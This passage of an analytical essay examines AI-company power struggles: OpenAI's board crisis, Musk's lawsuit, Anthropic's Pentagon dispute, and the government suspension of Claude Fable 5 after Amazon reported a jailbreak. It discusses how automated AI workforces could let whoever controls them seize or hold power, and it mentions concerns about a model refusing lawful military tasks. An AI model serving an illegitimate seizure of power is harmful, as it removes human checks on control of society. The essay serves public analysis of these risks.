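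Employees had reasons to sign the letter besides confidence in Altman. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many may also have signed because their colleagues had. Singh's theory of coups, in which officers join the side they expect to win, fits how the signatures accumulated. Everyone could see the total rising, and each new name made it safer to add another. Sutskever changed sides three days after helping to dismiss Altman.

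If AI had done the employees' work, the letter would have mattered much less. If 40 engineers and a large number of AI systems could have run OpenAI, the board would have needed to keep only those 40, and it could have offered each of them far more than it could offer each of 770 people. With full automation, the board's vote would have been enough to remove Altman if the systems obeyed the board, but he could have ignored the vote if he alone could give them orders.

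Microsoft would have become more important in either case, because the AI workforce would have run on computers rented from it. It could have sided with either Altman or the board and switched off the other's AI workforce. Automation would therefore have shifted the decision from hundreds of employees to the few people who controlled the passwords and data centres.

### The later contest for OpenAI

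Altman still leads OpenAI three years later. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board as part of the settlement, and Altman regained his own seat in March 2024 after a law firm reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust. Nobody inside the company has since come close to removing him.

The charity also kept its formal power, but only after another dispute. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. Under the structure that took effect that October, the charity appoints the company's directors and owns about 26% of the company, while Microsoft owns about 27%. At first, the charity's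 board and the company's board had nearly the same members. The directors can legally dismiss Altman, but they would still need enough staff to stay afterwards.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded its competitor xAI, tried to buy control of OpenAI and to win it in court. In February 2025 a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's charity, and OpenAI's board refused. His lawsuit, filed in 2024, reached trial in Oakland in 2026. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all his claims.

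Musk called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had never made a binding promise to remain purely non-profit, and they described the lawsuit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor. In June another judge dismissed a separate lawsuit by xAI, finding that it had not shown OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

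The May ruling left control of OpenAI unchanged and did not settle whether its leaders had broken their founding promises. Claims for breach of a charitable trust had to be filed within three years. Musk argued that he had not understood how far OpenAI had changed until 2023, while OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier. Such a deadline is sensible for most business disputes, but it gives little protection against someone who takes control of an AI company gradually, because outsiders may not recognise what has happened until it is too late to sue.

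### Anthropic and the Pentagon

OpenAI's employees had leverage because the board could not replace them quickly. Anthropic had less leverage over the Pentagon, which could buy AI from other companies. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later failed to agree on how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States.

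In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The label allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. The government relied on two laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. So Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

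| Law | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal district court in San Francisco | August 2026: unlawful, and an unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public criticism |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

The judges disagreed mainly about whether the government's motives and Anthropic's intentions mattered. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, in Washington, accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the law is concerned with what the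 company does, "not why Anthropic does it". He thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor openly and honestly enforcing its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

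The ruling shows how a government that buys AI can see a company's safeguard as a threat. A buyer who fears secret loyalties has good reason to distrust a supplier that can change how the system behaves. But Anthropic's restrictions were public, and they covered uses that could help a president gain power over the population. If a government can exclude any supplier whose AI refuses a task the government considers lawful, suppliers have a financial reason to build AI that never refuses.

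On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, Anthropic keeps its restrictions and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work. The Washington ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

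### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but the Commerce Department briefly stopped almost everyone from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted organisations to use in finding software weaknesses before attackers did.

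On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but Anthropic refused.

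Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter just after 5 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The letter told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply and finished by 10 p.m., according to The Decoder.

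The government and the company give different reasons for the order. Officials argued that the jailbreak gave users dangerous abilities to attack computers. They also said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a cybersecurity executive order Trump signed on 2 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials reportedly feared unauthorised access from China.

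Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat and that the technique revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some from competitors and older ones of its own. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability in Amazon's report.

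Anthropic's technical case is more detailed than the government's, but most of the evidence for it comes from the company itself. Anthropic ran the tests, and an outside expert who called the order disproportionate had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The government did not publish the order, the evidence or the legal basis. Amazon's warning clearly prompted the order, but it is much less clear whether officials acted because the danger was serious, because they were angry with Anthropic, or both.

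Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the directive's likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used this power so broadly, against every foreigner in the world.

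The standoff lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised to let the government test important new models before their release, to quickly share information about jailbreaks, and to give government researchers staff time and computing power.

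Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of the government switching off its models again could have frightened investors. The truce still held in September, when Anthropic signed an agreement with the White House four days after losing to the Pentagon in court.

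This episode gives some support to MacAskill's argument that governments can override companies, since Anthropic obeyed within five hours. But the government only stopped a model. It did not take the weights, run the model itself or direct it against anyone, and it relied on Anthropic's engineers to shut the model down. A company that refused might have forced the government to get a court order or pressure the owners of the data centres.

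The government also learned of the alleged danger from a private company, Amazon, which owns a large data centre that Anthropic uses. Amazon had the skill to test Fable and the access to call a cabinet member. Because of competition and shared infrastructure, officials received a warning they might not have produced themselves. If one company were far ahead of all the others, there might be nobody outside it who could examine its models well enough to raise the alarm.

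### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the administration had moved to a much lighter approach. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for all AI, so the title does not imply that any system is superhuman. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the government for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

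The accord has four layers of checks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and later government statements. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, and a separate internal team is to make sure the monitoring works. An external auditor then examines the company, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the results. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start that the whole industry could accept.

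These commitments are voluntary, so a company would not break any law merely by ignoring them. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from another law firm, Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary commitments can still influence what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That might help someone who sued a careless developer, but it would do little to stop a chief executive who had already used AI to take power.

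The final check failed at OpenAI in 2023. An independent board committee can conclude from an auditor's report that the chief executive is dangerous, but it still needs the staff, or the AI that has replaced them, to follow its decision.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Hegseth is a member, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Its charter, which reporters had seen but the White House had not released, includes a proposal to consider legally requiring laboratories to report security breaches. Some Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for laws.

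At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group asked a panel of presidential science advisers to study three areas, including the control of AI models and accountability for them, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). On 3 December, members of the group met the accord's six signatories and set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

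| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether models behave as intended |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance |

The accord and the task force alone give the government little control over AI companies. Older laws on exports and military purchases give officials much more power, and wide discretion over when to use it. Officials used these laws against Anthropic twice in five months. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that access to Fable returned in June only after several agency heads had approved Anthropic's changes. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent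 process set out in law. Without one, a president could use the same powers to protect the public or to punish a company that resisted the president's own plans.

### What larger stakes would change

The losers in these disputes had far less at stake than the many dictators who faced prison, exile or death when they fell. Altman had a job waiting at Microsoft, and the directors who dismissed him could return to other work. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, about 0.02% of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic far more than the contract, since defence contractors may also drop Claude, but it does not threaten the company's survival.

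In the earlier calculation of an insider's choice, a bigger prize makes a plot worth attempting at a lower chance of success. With ordinary stakes, people usually do better by appealing, negotiating or resigning than by breaking the law. But a director who might otherwise accept defeat, or a president deciding whether to obey a court, could behave differently if the winner would control most of the economy for good.

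Court rulings also work only if officials carry them out. Judge Lin could rule against the Pentagon because the government still follows court orders, at least often enough that companies think suing is worthwhile. Contracts also depend on the government following court orders, and a ruler with obedient machines could stop doing so.

Everyone involved also had alternatives. OpenAI's staff could join Microsoft, the Pentagon could buy another company's models, and Anthropic could sell Claude to other customers. The parties could therefore separate without either one defeating the other. Under concentrated control, there might be no other important employer, supplier or customer, and a person who left would give up all influence over the technology.

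The number of cases is also small. The boardroom dispute, Musk's lawsuit, the Pentagon's blacklisting and the suspension of Fable have all ended, or so far continued, without violence. If half of all such disputes turned violent, four in a row would still stay peaceful about 6% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the four cases as independent. They involve two AI companies in one country with strong courts, and the last two were between the same company and the same administration. The sample also includes only disputes that became public, so it would miss a chief executive quietly gaining control of a board or a government quietly obtaining special access to a model.

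A case would be more informative if someone expected to lose control of a leading AI system permanently, had the means to resist, and gave it up anyway.
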